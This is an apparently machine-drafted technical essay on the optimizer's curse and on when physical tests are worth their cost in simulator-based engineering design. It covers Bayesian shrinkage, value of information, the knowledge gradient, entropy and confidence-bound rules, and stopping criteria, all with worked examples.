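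Engineers can make progress in separating random variation from unknown constants and still run into simulator error. *An Integrated Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization for solving the 2025 NASA-DNV Challenge* (Rocchetta, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) addresses a design problem whose inputs included both. The team could query the system ten times and received 100 samples per query. They noticed that the ratios of certain outputs did not depend on the random inputs, so they could use these ratios to learn about the constants alone. By the seventh query, with a tolerance of 0.01 on the mismatch, they had narrowed one constant from a range of 0 to 1 down to 0.22 to 0.38, although another still ranged from 0.01 to 0.63.

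At very small tolerances, however, no values of the constants matched the data. Rocchetta and colleagues suspect that the simulator they ran locally differed from the remote one. In some cases, the average performance in the data also fell outside their predicted bounds. Their uncertainty model included a distribution for the random inputs and a set of possible values for the constants, but no term for an error that remained whatever values the inputs and constants took.

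## Why the best-scoring design tends to disappoint

Even a well-calibrated simulator has an unknown error for every untested design. Choosing the design with the highest score favours designs whose errors inflate their scores, so the chosen design tends to perform worse in reality than its score predicts. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize, and many researchers use the two names interchangeably.

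### The highest of several estimates

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is unbiased. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, although the option is worth 0.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, derives the general formula. The highest of n independent estimates is below v only if all n are below v, which has probability Φ(v)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of one estimate and φ is its density. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, and its mean is

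E[highest estimate] = ∫ v n Φ(v)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(v) dv

For three options this equals 3/(2√π), or 0.85. It rises to 1.54 for ten options and 2.51 for a hundred.

The options need not be equally good. Write Vᵢ for the estimate of option i and μᵢ for its true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then V_w is at least V_b, and μ_w is at most μ_b, so

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b

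The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them. The left-hand side, the analyst's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

Disappointment is smaller when the options differ more, because the best option is then more likely to score highest. The disappointment figures below are for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. They come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper's figures were too low because of a simulation error. At Δ = 1, for example, it gave 0.22.

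| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of value and does not mean the decision was bad. With three equal options, the analyst loses nothing by picking any of them. The inflated estimate does harm when she compares it with something outside that set. Suppose a company already sells a product worth 0.5 and considers replacing it with one of three new designs, each worth 0. The highest of the three estimates exceeds 0.5 about two times in three, and each time the company would replace a better product with a worse one.

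### What a wider search adds

A fast simulator makes it easy to score a hundred designs instead of three. If all the designs are equally good, the wider search raises the winning score without finding a better design. Usually some designs are better than others, so the increase comes partly from a better design and partly from error in the scores.

Design C from the previous section shows how the two parts grow. There the engineer's prior for the true objective had a mean of 6 and a variance of 12, and the simulator had an independent bias with a variance of 4. If the same figures hold for many independent designs, the scores have a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. The winner's score then averages 6 plus 4 times the mean of the highest estimate:

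| Designs scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 2.51 |

A quarter of the winning design's lead over the prior mean is error, because the bias contributes a quarter of the variance of the scores. Going from three designs to a hundred raises the winning score by 6.6 points and real performance by about 5, so the wider search is well worth doing, even though the score overstates the improvement.

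The table assumes that the errors at different designs are independent. Smith and Winkler expect them to be positively correlated, since estimates often share an ingredient. Every plan for developing an oil field, for example, may rely on the same estimate of the oil in place. An error in that shared estimate does not help any one design win. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ and the designs are equally good, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For a hundred designs, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.51 standard deviations of error to 1.77. A hundred small variations on one design have highly correlated errors, so they inflate the winning score much less than a hundred unrelated designs would.

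The expected disappointment also depends on how the error relates to the score. In Marco and colleagues' model, the error is independent of the simulator's output, so choosing a high score does not select for a favourable error, and the expected disappointment is zero. An engineer who adopts that model therefore assumes that her simulator does not produce the curse.

### Shrinking the winning score

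Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence about the true value and to combine it with a prior. If true values have mean m and variance A, and the errors have variance σ², the posterior mean for a design with score s is

E[f | s] = m + [A / (A + σ²)] (s − m)

This formula shrinks the score towards the prior mean, and shrinks it more when the error variance is larger. For the winner among a hundred designs, it gives 6 + 0.75 × (16.0 − 6) = 13.5, which is the winner's average true value in the table.

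The agreement does not depend on the normal distribution. The scores determine which design the engineer chooses, and the expected true value of that design, given the scores, is by definition its posterior mean. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so zero on average. This holds for any rule that picks a design from the scores alone. An unbiased score lacks this property because it is right on average for a given true value, but the engineer knows the scores and not the true values.

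If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged and only lowers the engineer's expectations. If some are less reliable than others, it can change her choice. Suppose an unusual design D scores 11, but the simulator's error variance for it is 12 instead of 4. Its posterior mean is 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5. Design C scored only 10, but its posterior mean is 9, so C is the better choice.

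*Meta-analysis with a single study* evaluates shrinkage on a large set of simulated trials. Among the trials with statistically significant results, the unbiased estimates overstated the effect size by 0.21 on average, while the Bayesian estimates understated it by 0.01. Shrinkage also reduced the root mean squared error from 0.42 to 0.29.

### What the prior has to get right

The zero-disappointment result assumes that the prior describes how true values vary. Suppose the engineer sets A at 36 when it is really 12. She shrinks the scores too little and expects 15.0 from the winner among a hundred designs, 1.5 too high. If she sets A at 4, she expects 11.0, 2.5 too low, and she may reject a good design.

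The prior must also match how the selection happens. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, compare two cases from online product experiments. If a company tests many different changes and launches the promising ones, the ordinary posterior needs no correction for selection. If the company tests one change many times and analyses only the tests that passed, the posterior does need a correction, because the true effect stays the same while the company discards the unlucky readings. An engineer who runs a random simulator repeatedly on one design and keeps the best score also needs to correct for selection.

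With many scores, an analyst can learn something about the prior from the data. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, which deals with genetic studies, describes a method based on Tweedie's formula. For an estimate z with an error variance of 1,

E[μ | z] = z + d/dz log p(z)

where p(z) is the density of all the estimates. The analyst can estimate p(z) from thousands of genetic variants without ever specifying a prior. The method does require the error variance, though. Geneticists can calculate it from their samples, but the engineer needs physical tests to estimate it for her simulator.

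Using one prior for every experiment may also shrink an exceptional result too much. Mudd and colleagues therefore give experiment i its own factor λᵢ, so the prior variance becomes λᵢA and the weight on the estimate becomes λᵢA/(λᵢA + σᵢ²). Results far from the prior mean tend to get a larger λᵢ. In the example above, a factor of 3 would raise the weight from 0.75 to 0.9.

On 167 real experiments that each had a replication, the hybrid method had a mean absolute error of 0.00101, compared with 0.00112 for ordinary shrinkage. Its error was about a fifth lower than the raw estimates' 0.00128. The nominal 90 per cent intervals of all three methods covered 91 or 92 per cent of the outcomes, so the benefit was in the point estimates. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct, and the hybrid was more robust when the prior was wrong. Both methods assume that each raw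 estimate is unbiased and has a known standard error. That is reasonable for a randomised experiment with many users, but a simulator's score is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

An analyst without a credible prior can choose a design on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other, but this leaves less data for each step. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, avoid the split by calculating the optimistic bias analytically and subtracting it. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, their corrected estimate identified the best optimiser setting, while the uncorrected estimate was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic.

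### An accurate model that picks a worthless design

Splitting the data helps when the errors come from noise, which differs between the halves, but not when they are systematic and therefore the same in both. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise.

A design is a number x between 0 and 1. Its real performance rises in a straight line to a peak p at x = t₀ and then falls in a straight line to zero at x = 1:

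f(x) = p x / t₀  for x ≤ t₀

f(x) = p (1 − x) / (1 − t₀)  for x > t₀

A machine that performs better at higher speeds until it starts to break down would behave roughly like this. The analyst has unlimited, exact observations spread evenly over the range, and she fits a line through the origin, βx. Least squares gives β = E[x f(x)] / E[x²]. The numerator is (1 + t₀)p/6 and the denominator is 1/3, so

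β = (1 + t₀) p / 2

Since β is positive, the model's best design is x = 1. That design's predicted performance is (1 + t₀)p/2, but its real performance is zero.

If performance peaks at 10 when x = 0.99, the model predicts 9.95 for the chosen design. Its mean squared error over the whole range is (1 − t₀)(3 + t₀)p²/12 = 0.33, so its typical error is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it explains 96 per cent of the variance in performance. Below x = 0.99, its error never exceeds 0.15. Almost all the error lies in the last hundredth of the range, which is where the optimiser finds its chosen design.

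Several common safeguards fail here:

- High accuracy on new data does not help, because accuracy is an average over the whole range and the optimiser picks a single point.
- Randomised data prevent confounding, which would arise if, say, engineers had tried high speeds only on their best machines. The data in this example are already free of confounding, but a straight line still cannot represent the fall.
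- Sample splitting, in the form that Bastani and colleagues criticise, means choosing a design with a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half. Both halves produce the same line, so the second model also predicts 9.95. The model's stability across samples is no reassurance for the same reason.

If the analyst had used the second half to check the real outcomes for designs between 0.999 and 1, instead of fitting another line, she would have found an average of 0.5. With only one design parameter, a plot would also have shown the fall. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice, but argue that a similar error can occur in far more places when a problem has many parameters. An analyst with twenty parameters cannot plot them all, and she may have no observations near the design she chose.

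A more flexible model would fit the fall, but analysts usually regularise flexible models, penalising complicated fits to avoid fitting noise, and this can itself cause errors. Bastani and colleagues give a second example in which the model family contains the truth and regularisation alone causes the error. In engineering terms, suppose a product's performance is bx, where x describes the customer's conditions and averages zero, and the choice between motors A and B makes no difference. Nearly all past products used motor B, so the data barely distinguish an effect of x from an effect of x that occurs only with motor B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits b equally between the two effects. The fitted model then predicts bx with motor B but only bx/2 with motor A. When x is negative, bx/2 is the higher number, so the model recommends motor A and predicts an improvement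 that does not exist. If x has a standard normal distribution, this false gain averages about 0.2b over all customers. A model fitted to fresh data predicts it again, because the penalty splits b the same way each time.

### A dispute over refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues also surveyed 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two evaluated the decision with a model of the same kind, and 35 used the same fitted model for both optimisation and evaluation.

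To see how large the resulting error could be, researchers simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations in the United States to raise employment. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat any other on average. A published method, trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, still estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent. The method can therefore estimate a large gain where none exists, but this does not prove that the published gains were false.

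Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, used the real data to re-estimate the algorithm's gains. One of their methods, inverse probability weighting, uses no outcome model. It uses only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. On the original data, where 33.7 per cent of refugees found work, the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.4 to 28.8. On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

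Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models shrink predictions towards the average enough to offset it. The estimates on the original data are free of the model's bias and fit that explanation, but their intervals are too wide to rule out that much of the predicted gain was spurious.

### Choosing a gain that data can confirm

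To make direct evidence more decisive, the same three critics had already proposed choosing a policy partly by how likely a later evaluation is to confirm its benefit (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*). A policy here is a rule that assigns treatments to people, possibly at random. For each policy, they calculate the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. They then find the policies for which neither can be raised without lowering the other, and the user picks one. The later evaluation applies inverse probability weighting to a held-out set of real outcomes.

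The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the old one and makes a small improvement with high confidence. A policy that departs further may have a higher expected outcome, but fewer past cases match its assignments, so the evaluation is noisier. In some unusual conditions, the z-score of the policy with the highest expected outcome falls towards zero as the number of people grows. In simulations, choosing policies by expected z-score found improvements that the evaluation could confirm when ordinary optimisation did not.

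The method still uses a predictive model to propose policies, so a bad model can lead to a bad policy, though the held-out outcomes should show that the policy is bad. It also needs past data in which every treatment had a known, positive probability of being assigned to every person. An online retailer may have such data about its discounts, but an engineer who has found a promising new design in a simulator does not, because nobody has built it.

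### Testing the winner afresh

She can build the winning design and test it. The measurement noise is independent of the simulator errors that helped the design win, so the reading is right on average, no matter how many designs she scored or what pattern the errors follow. In the straight-line example, a test at x = 1 would return about 0 instead of 9.95. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes the same principle in genetics, estimating a variant's effect from people outside the sample that singled it out.

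One reading is still noisy, so the engineer should combine it with what she already believes. Before the test, the winner among a hundred designs had a posterior mean of 13.5 and a variance of 3. If the test has a noise variance of 1 and gives a result of 12, her new estimate is 13.5 + 0.75 × (12 − 13.5) = 12.4. She should not average the reading with the raw score of 16, because that would bring the selection bias back.

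Picking the highest test result can also inflate the estimate. If a designer tests five equally good finalists once each and reports the highest reading, she overstates that finalist's performance by 1.16 standard deviations of the noise on average. To avoid this, she can test the chosen finalist again and report only the new reading, or apply shrinkage to all five readings.

A fresh test corrects her estimate of the chosen design but may not show her what to build instead. After a reading of 0 at x = 1, she knows the straight line is badly wrong there, but she still needs tests at other designs to find the peak at 0.99.

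## Calculating what a physical test is worth

A fresh test of the winning design tells the engineer how good it is, but she may not need to know. If she would build the same design after any plausible reading, the test cannot improve her choice. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave decision analysts a way to price a test by its effect on the choice. The value of information is the expected performance of the design she will choose after seeing the result, minus the expected performance of the one she would choose now:

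V = E[ maxₓ E[f(x) | y] ] − maxₓ E[f(x)]

Here y is the reading, and the outer average runs over all the readings she thinks possible, weighted by their probability. V is in units of performance, so she has to convert the cost of the test to the same units. If one point of performance is worth £50,000 to her company, a £5,000 test is equivalent to 0.1 points.

### One test of design A

Her estimates for designs A and B are 10 and 9, so without a test she builds A. A test of A will change A's estimated lead over B from 1 to some new value L. Before the test she cannot know which way the lead will move, and its average must stay at 1, since otherwise she ought to change her estimate now. With normal errors and normal noise,

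L = 1 + sZ

where Z is a standard normal variable and s is the standard deviation of the change. If L stays positive, she builds A as she would have done anyway, and the test has gained her nothing. If L is negative, she builds B and expects to do better by −L. The value of the test is therefore the average of −L over the readings that make her switch:

V = ∫ (−1 − sz) φ(z) dz, for z from −∞ to −1/s

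V = s [φ(1/s) − (1/s) Φ(−1/s)]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For a lead of Δ instead of 1, Δ/s replaces 1/s.

To find s, suppose that the simulator's error has standard deviation σ at each design, that the two errors have correlation ρ, and that the measurement noise has standard deviation η. The test moves the estimate for A by σ²/√(σ² + η²) times Z and moves the estimate for B by ρ times as much, so

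s = (1 − ρ) σ² / √(σ² + η²)

| Error at each design, σ | Correlation, ρ | Noise, η | s | Value of testing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |

In the top row, she switches to B if the reading is below 9. She gives such a reading a probability of 31 per cent, and switching then gains her 1.28 points on average, so the test is worth 0.31 × 1.28 = 0.40. If the test costs 0.1, she should run it. With an error of 0.5, the probability of a reading below 9 is only 2 per cent and the average gain is 0.19. The test is then worth 0.004, and she should build A straight away.

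The value falls about ninetyfold when the error falls fourfold, so the engineer's estimate of σ matters a lot. A rough estimate may still be enough, because the test costs 0.1 and both values are far from that. Measurement noise matters less in this example. Noise as large as the simulator's error halves the value to 0.20, which still justifies the test. The row with a correlation of 0.5 uses the figures from the first worked example, in which she tested A and measured 8. That test was worth 0.06, so at a cost of 0.1 she should not have run it.

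She can also calculate the most that any amount of testing could be worth. If she learned the true performance of both designs, the change in the lead would have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) = 2.83, and the formula gives 0.70. With errors of 0.5 instead of 2, it gives 0.025, so no programme of tests could justify a cost of 0.1.

### Errors that the designs share

The bottom row of the table has the same large error as the top row, but the errors at A and B have a correlation of 0.8. A reading of 7 for A now also lowers the estimate for B by 2.4, from 9 to 6.6, so A stays ahead. She would switch to B only if A read below 5. As with the fully shared errors earlier, the test mostly reveals error that does not affect the choice.

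Shared error matters as soon as she has an alternative that does not depend on the simulator. Suppose her company already sells a product that performs at 8, as years of use have shown, and she may keep it instead of building A or B. Let the errors at A and B be fully shared, with a standard deviation of 2. A test is then worthless for choosing between A and B, but for choosing between A and the existing product the lead is 2 and s is 2, so a noise-free test is worth

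2 [φ(1) − Φ(−1)] = 0.17

This exceeds the cost of 0.1. The same test of the same design may or may not be worth running, depending on her other options. She should therefore list every option, including building nothing, before calculating anything.

### Why free information cannot hurt on average

None of the values in the table is negative, and the reason is general. After any reading y, the engineer picks the design with the highest updated estimate, so for every y

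maxₓ E[f(x) | y] ≥ E[f(A) | y]

Averaged over the possible readings, the left side is her expected performance with the test. The right side is E[f(A)] = 10, her expected performance without it, because updated estimates average to the original estimate. The test's value is therefore at least zero, and exactly zero if no reading would change her choice. Tolpin and Shimony (2009) rely on the same fact in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* to argue that further measurements cannot lower the expected value of a measurement plan.

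The theorem applies to the average outcome, so a noisy reading can still make her abandon the better design in a particular case. It also holds only if she can ignore the result and the test costs no money, causes no wear on the equipment and doesn't make her miss a deadline.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the engineer's model is correct. The proof uses that model both to weight each possible reading by its probability and to update her estimates. If the model is wrong, real readings may not follow those probabilities, and her updated estimates may not be right on average. Her model was wrong in the earlier example, where she treated fully shared errors as independent and switched to the worse design. With a noise-free test, she would switch 31 per cent of the time and lose a point each time she did, so a free test that she valued at 0.40 points would lose her 0.31 points on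 average.

### The knowledge gradient

With a simulator and many designs, the engineer has to choose a source as well as a design: she can simulate any candidate or test it. The knowledge gradient extends the two-design calculation to this problem. Poloczek and colleagues define it for source ℓ at design x as the expected rise in the best estimate, divided by the cost:

KG(ℓ, x) = E[ maxₓ′ μₙ₊₁(x′) − maxₓ′ μₙ(x′) ] / c_ℓ(x)

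Both μₙ and μₙ₊₁, calculated before and after the evaluation, estimate the true objective, even when the evaluation is a simulation. The cost may depend on the design as well as the source. Poloczek and colleagues note that experiments can become harder or more expensive under extreme conditions.

The calculation is less forbidding than the nested maximum suggests. A single evaluation produces a single surprise, Z, and every estimate moves in proportion to it. Estimate i becomes aᵢ + bᵢZ, where aᵢ is its present value and bᵢ is the covariance between the true performance of design i and the planned reading, divided by the reading's standard deviation. Plotted against Z, the estimates are straight lines, and the highest of them forms a chain of segments with a corner wherever the leading design changes. Poloczek and colleagues use an earlier result for the expected rise:

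Σᵢ (bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ) u(−|dᵢ|), where u(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

Here dᵢ is the value of Z at corner i. Designs that never lead do not appear in the sum. For A and B there is one corner, the difference in slopes is s, and |d| is 1/s, so the sum reduces to the formula for V.

The hundred designs from the previous section illustrate how to use the rule to choose between simulation and testing. The true performance of each design has a mean of 6 and a variance of 12, the simulator's independent bias has a variance of 4, and test noise has a variance of 1. As in Marco and colleagues' work, a simulation takes 1 second and a test takes 30 seconds. Before any evaluation, all the estimates are 6. The change in a design's estimate would have a standard deviation of 12/√16 = 3 from simulating it and 12/√13 = 3.33 from testing it. After a hundred simulations, typical estimates for the winner and the runner-up are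 13.5 and 12.4, each with a remaining variance of 3.

| Stage | Next evaluation | Expected gain | Gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing evaluated | Simulate a design | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Nothing evaluated | Test a design | 1.33 | 0.044 |
| A hundred designs simulated | Simulate a new design | 0.006 | 0.0060 |
| A hundred designs simulated | Test the winner | 0.20 | 0.0067 |

At the start, a test is worth slightly more than a simulation but costs thirty times as much, so the rule is to simulate. Each further simulation is less likely to find a design that beats the leader, while it remains uncertain whether the leader is really better than the runner-up. After about a hundred simulations, one more is worth only 3 per cent as much as a test. That is just below the cost ratio of 1/30, so the rule is to switch to the laboratory.

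Each lead in this calculation is the difference between two shrunken estimates. If we used the raw scores instead, about 16.0 and 14.6, the winner would seem to lead by 1.4 rather than 1.1, and the test would seem to be worth 0.14 rather than 0.20. An engineer who accepts the raw winning score therefore also undervalues the test that would check it.

Poloczek and colleagues choose the design and the source jointly. An earlier method by Lam and colleagues chose the design by expected improvement and then the source by a separate heuristic.

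In practice, the algorithm compares estimates over a finite set of designs spread across the range. Poloczek and colleagues prove that, with any chosen probability below one, the final choice falls short of the best design by at most a constant times the largest gap in that set as evaluations accumulate. A finer set reduces the possible shortfall but takes more computing. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process model is correct.

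### Entropy per unit of effort

Marco and colleagues also divide an expected gain by effort, but their gain is the fall in uncertainty about which design is best. They measure that uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that design x is the best one on the real system. The entropy is zero when the engineer is sure which design is best. At each step they maximise

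E[ΔH] / t

where t is the time that a simulation or an experiment takes. They consider entropy suitable because it measures information from both sources in the same unit, even when one is much noisier than the other. Computing it takes several approximations, including a grid of designs that is finer where the best design is likely to be.

This measure does not account for how much better the best design is. In the top row of the first table, A has a 64 per cent chance of being the better design, which gives an entropy of 0.94 bits. If we divide the lead and the errors by a hundred, A leads by 0.01 and each error is 0.02. A still has a 64 per cent chance of being better, and a noise-free test of A removes as much entropy as before, but the value of the test falls from 0.40 to 0.004. An engineer who could run only one of these two tests would have no reason, based on entropy, to choose the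 more valuable one.

Poloczek and colleagues also object that entropy rules reduce regret only indirectly. This objection is weaker when the designs differ widely in performance, because knowing which one is best is then more valuable. It matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates tend to be close in performance.

### Confidence bounds and a known limit on the error

A different family of methods does without an expected gain. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, assume that the simulator's error never exceeds a known limit ζ at any design. Simulation then gives an upper bound on real performance, and physical tests give another. At each design the method keeps the lower of the two:

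U(x) = min{ μ_sim(x) + √β σ_sim(x) + ζ,  μ_test(x) + √β σ_test(x) }

The estimates μ_sim and μ_test come from separate Gaussian processes, each fitted only to data from its own source, and β sets how wide the bounds are. The next design is the one with the highest U(x). The method simulates that design if √β σ_sim(x) is at least a threshold γ, because another simulation would still be informative. Otherwise, it runs a physical test, because even perfect knowledge of the simulator would leave real performance uncertain by ±ζ.

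Suppose the engineer has simulated every design and knows that the error never exceeds 3. Design A, with a score of 10, must perform at 7 or better. No design with a score below 4 can reach 7, so she can discard those designs without testing them. Among the rest, A has the highest upper bound, 13, so she tests it first. If a noise-free test gives 8, A's bound drops to 8 while B's is still 12, so she tests B next because it could be better. The method does not compare the value of finding out with the price of the test. Cost enters only through the threshold γ. In their theory, Kandasamy and colleagues set γ from the costs of the sources and the limit ζ, but more aggressive thresholds worked better in their experiments.

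The strong assumption allows strong guarantees. Most physical tests are run on designs whose simulated performance is within roughly ζ + 3γ of the real optimum, so the bound on regret depends on the size of that region instead of the whole range of designs. The region is small when the simulator is accurate. Even with a poor simulator, the guarantee is no worse, up to constants, than for a method that uses only physical tests, once the budget is large enough to cover the early simulations. The method can also handle a simulator whose best design is far from the real one, provided ζ is correct.

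The limit is hard to know in practice. If the engineer sets ζ at 0.4 when the simulator underestimates B by 2, B's bound is 9.4 although B performs at 11. If A then tests at 9.8, she will discard B, the better design. If she sets ζ far too high, she can discard almost nothing and will test designs across the whole range. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation with Continuous Approximations* (2017), a follow-up to the same work, calls the uniform bound a strong assumption and replaces it with a model that shares information across sources.

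| Rule | What it maximises | How cost enters | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | Expected rise in the best estimate, per unit of cost | Divides the gain | A joint model of simulator and reality |
| Entropy per effort | Expected fall in uncertainty about which design is best, per unit of effort | Divides the gain | A joint model of simulator and reality |
| Confidence bounds | The highest performance a design could plausibly have | Through the threshold for leaving the simulator | A limit on the simulator's error at every design |

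The knowledge gradient is the most direct of the three methods for a designer who wants to improve the final product's performance. It is also the most sensitive to errors in the assumed variance of the simulator's bias, because that variance directly affects the expected gain. The confidence-bound method doesn't require a distribution for the error within its limit, so it may suit an engineer who can justify a worst-case error but doesn't know what error is typical.

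### Tests that pay only in combination

The knowledge gradient and the entropy rule both value an evaluation as if it were the last. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain why this "myopic" analysis is common. Computing the exact value is intractable because it requires considering every possible sequence of later observations, so analysts assume they will make only one more observation. The approximation is harmless as long as each test is worth less than the one before it, but that condition often fails at the start.

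Take the independent errors of 2 again and vary the number of tests of A. With n tests, the noise variance η² in the formula for s becomes η²/n:

| Tests of A | Value, noise of 2 | Value, noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

With a noise of 2, the first test is worth more than all later tests together, but with a noise of 10, two tests are worth ten times as much as one, and ten are worth about 150 times as much. If each test costs 0.005 at the higher noise, an engineer who looks only one step ahead expects a gain of 0.0007 from testing, so she skips the test and builds A, even though ten tests would have gained her 0.10 at a cost of 0.05.

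This is because a weak test almost never changes her choice. Economists have known about this effect since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains it geometrically. When there are few options, each is the best choice over a whole region of beliefs. Someone whose beliefs lie well inside a region stays there after seeing a small piece of evidence and makes the same choice, so the first small amount of information can be worth nothing.

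Tolpin and Shimony ran into this problem while tuning the settings of industrial imaging machines. Their one-step rule almost never measured a highly uncertain setting, even when several measurements would probably have shown it to be the best. They illustrate the problem with two items, one with a known value of 1 and the other with a normally distributed value with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The user gets a utility of 1 from an item worth more than 1, 0.5 from an item worth exactly 1, and nothing from an item worth less. Each measurement has a variance of 5 and subtracts 0.00144 from the utility. A single measurement is worth only about 0.0004, so the one-step rule stops before measuring anything, even though two measurements would break even and a longer series would give a net gain.

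Their remedy is to calculate the value of measuring one item repeatedly, for every number of repeats the budget allows, and to take the highest value. The rule then makes one measurement from the best batch and recalculates. They call it "blinkered" because it considers many future measurements, but only of a single item. In simulations with two items and a budget of five measurements, it reduced regret by up to 0.30 compared with the one-step rule, on a scale where the largest possible difference was 0.5. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the budget.

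The same effect changes how a designer should spread a fixed number of tests. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find that with many identical alternatives it is often better to ignore some than to test them all equally. Suppose the engineer has twenty designs with equal estimates and independent errors of 2, a noise of 10, and twenty tests. Testing each design once is worth 0.73. Testing five randomly chosen designs four times each is worth 0.87, even though she learns nothing about the other fifteen. Frazier and Powell also show that once each alternative has been measured enough times, further measurements are worth less and less.

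Shared errors produce a version of the problem that repeated tests of one design do not solve. With a correlation of 0.8 and no noise, a test of either A or B alone is worth 0.0008. Testing both is worth 0.15, because it reveals the true lead, which has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4 × 0.2) = 1.26 around the estimate of 1. A test of A alone mostly reveals the shared error, and the second test is needed to show how the error differs between the designs. If each test costs 0.05, the pair is worth running but neither test is worth running alone. The blinkered rule would also miss this pair, since it considers batches for only one design at a time. Tolpin and Shimony's wider scheme would find it, since it allows other batches, including one measurement of each item.

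This case is probably common, since variations on one design tend to share most of their error when run through the same simulator. An engineer who suspects it applies should calculate what a side-by-side comparison of the leading candidates would be worth before concluding that no test is worthwhile.

Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, bound the performance of the knowledge gradient, a one-step rule, after a finite number of measurements. The bound applies when the value of information is submodular, which means that a measurement adds less the more others have come before it. They show that this condition holds in a two-alternative case under their assumptions. It does not hold for A and B with shared errors, where the second test is worth far more than the first.

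### When to stop

A rule that ranks evaluations by gain divided by cost always puts one first, even if none is worth its cost. Poloczek and colleagues run their algorithm until the budget is gone. Marco and colleagues add a separate stopping criterion, set by hand. They stop once the estimate for the best design has barely moved over three iterations and its standard deviation is less than half the prior standard deviation of the simulator's error. This criterion shows that the search has settled, but it doesn't check whether further tests would cost more than they gain.

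The knowledge gradient can supply a stopping rule if the engineer assigns each second a value in points. After the hundred simulations, testing the winner gains 0.0067 points per second and another simulation gains 0.0060. If she values a second at 0.001 points, both are still worth running. If she values it at 0.01 points, neither is, and she should build the winner untested. Entropy per unit of effort can't be compared with the value of her time in this way, because a bit of information has no fixed value in performance.

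The ratio of gain to cost can also mislead an engineer who will run only one more evaluation. Suppose a simulation gains 0.01 at a cost of 0.001, and a test gains 0.40 at a cost of 0.1. The simulation has the higher ratio (10 against 4), but the test has the higher net gain (0.30 against 0.009). The ratio is suitable when she will spend a fixed budget on many evaluations, but gain minus cost is a better measure for choosing a single one.

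Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, build the price into the objective. They minimise the regret of the final choice plus the total cost of all evaluations. Their rule is to stop when no unevaluated design has an expected improvement greater than its cost:

E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)] ≤ c(x) for every unevaluated x

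where f* is the best value observed so far. Earlier rules that compared expected improvement or the knowledge gradient with the cost of a sample mostly assumed that every sample cost the same, and many others used thresholds that ignored cost.

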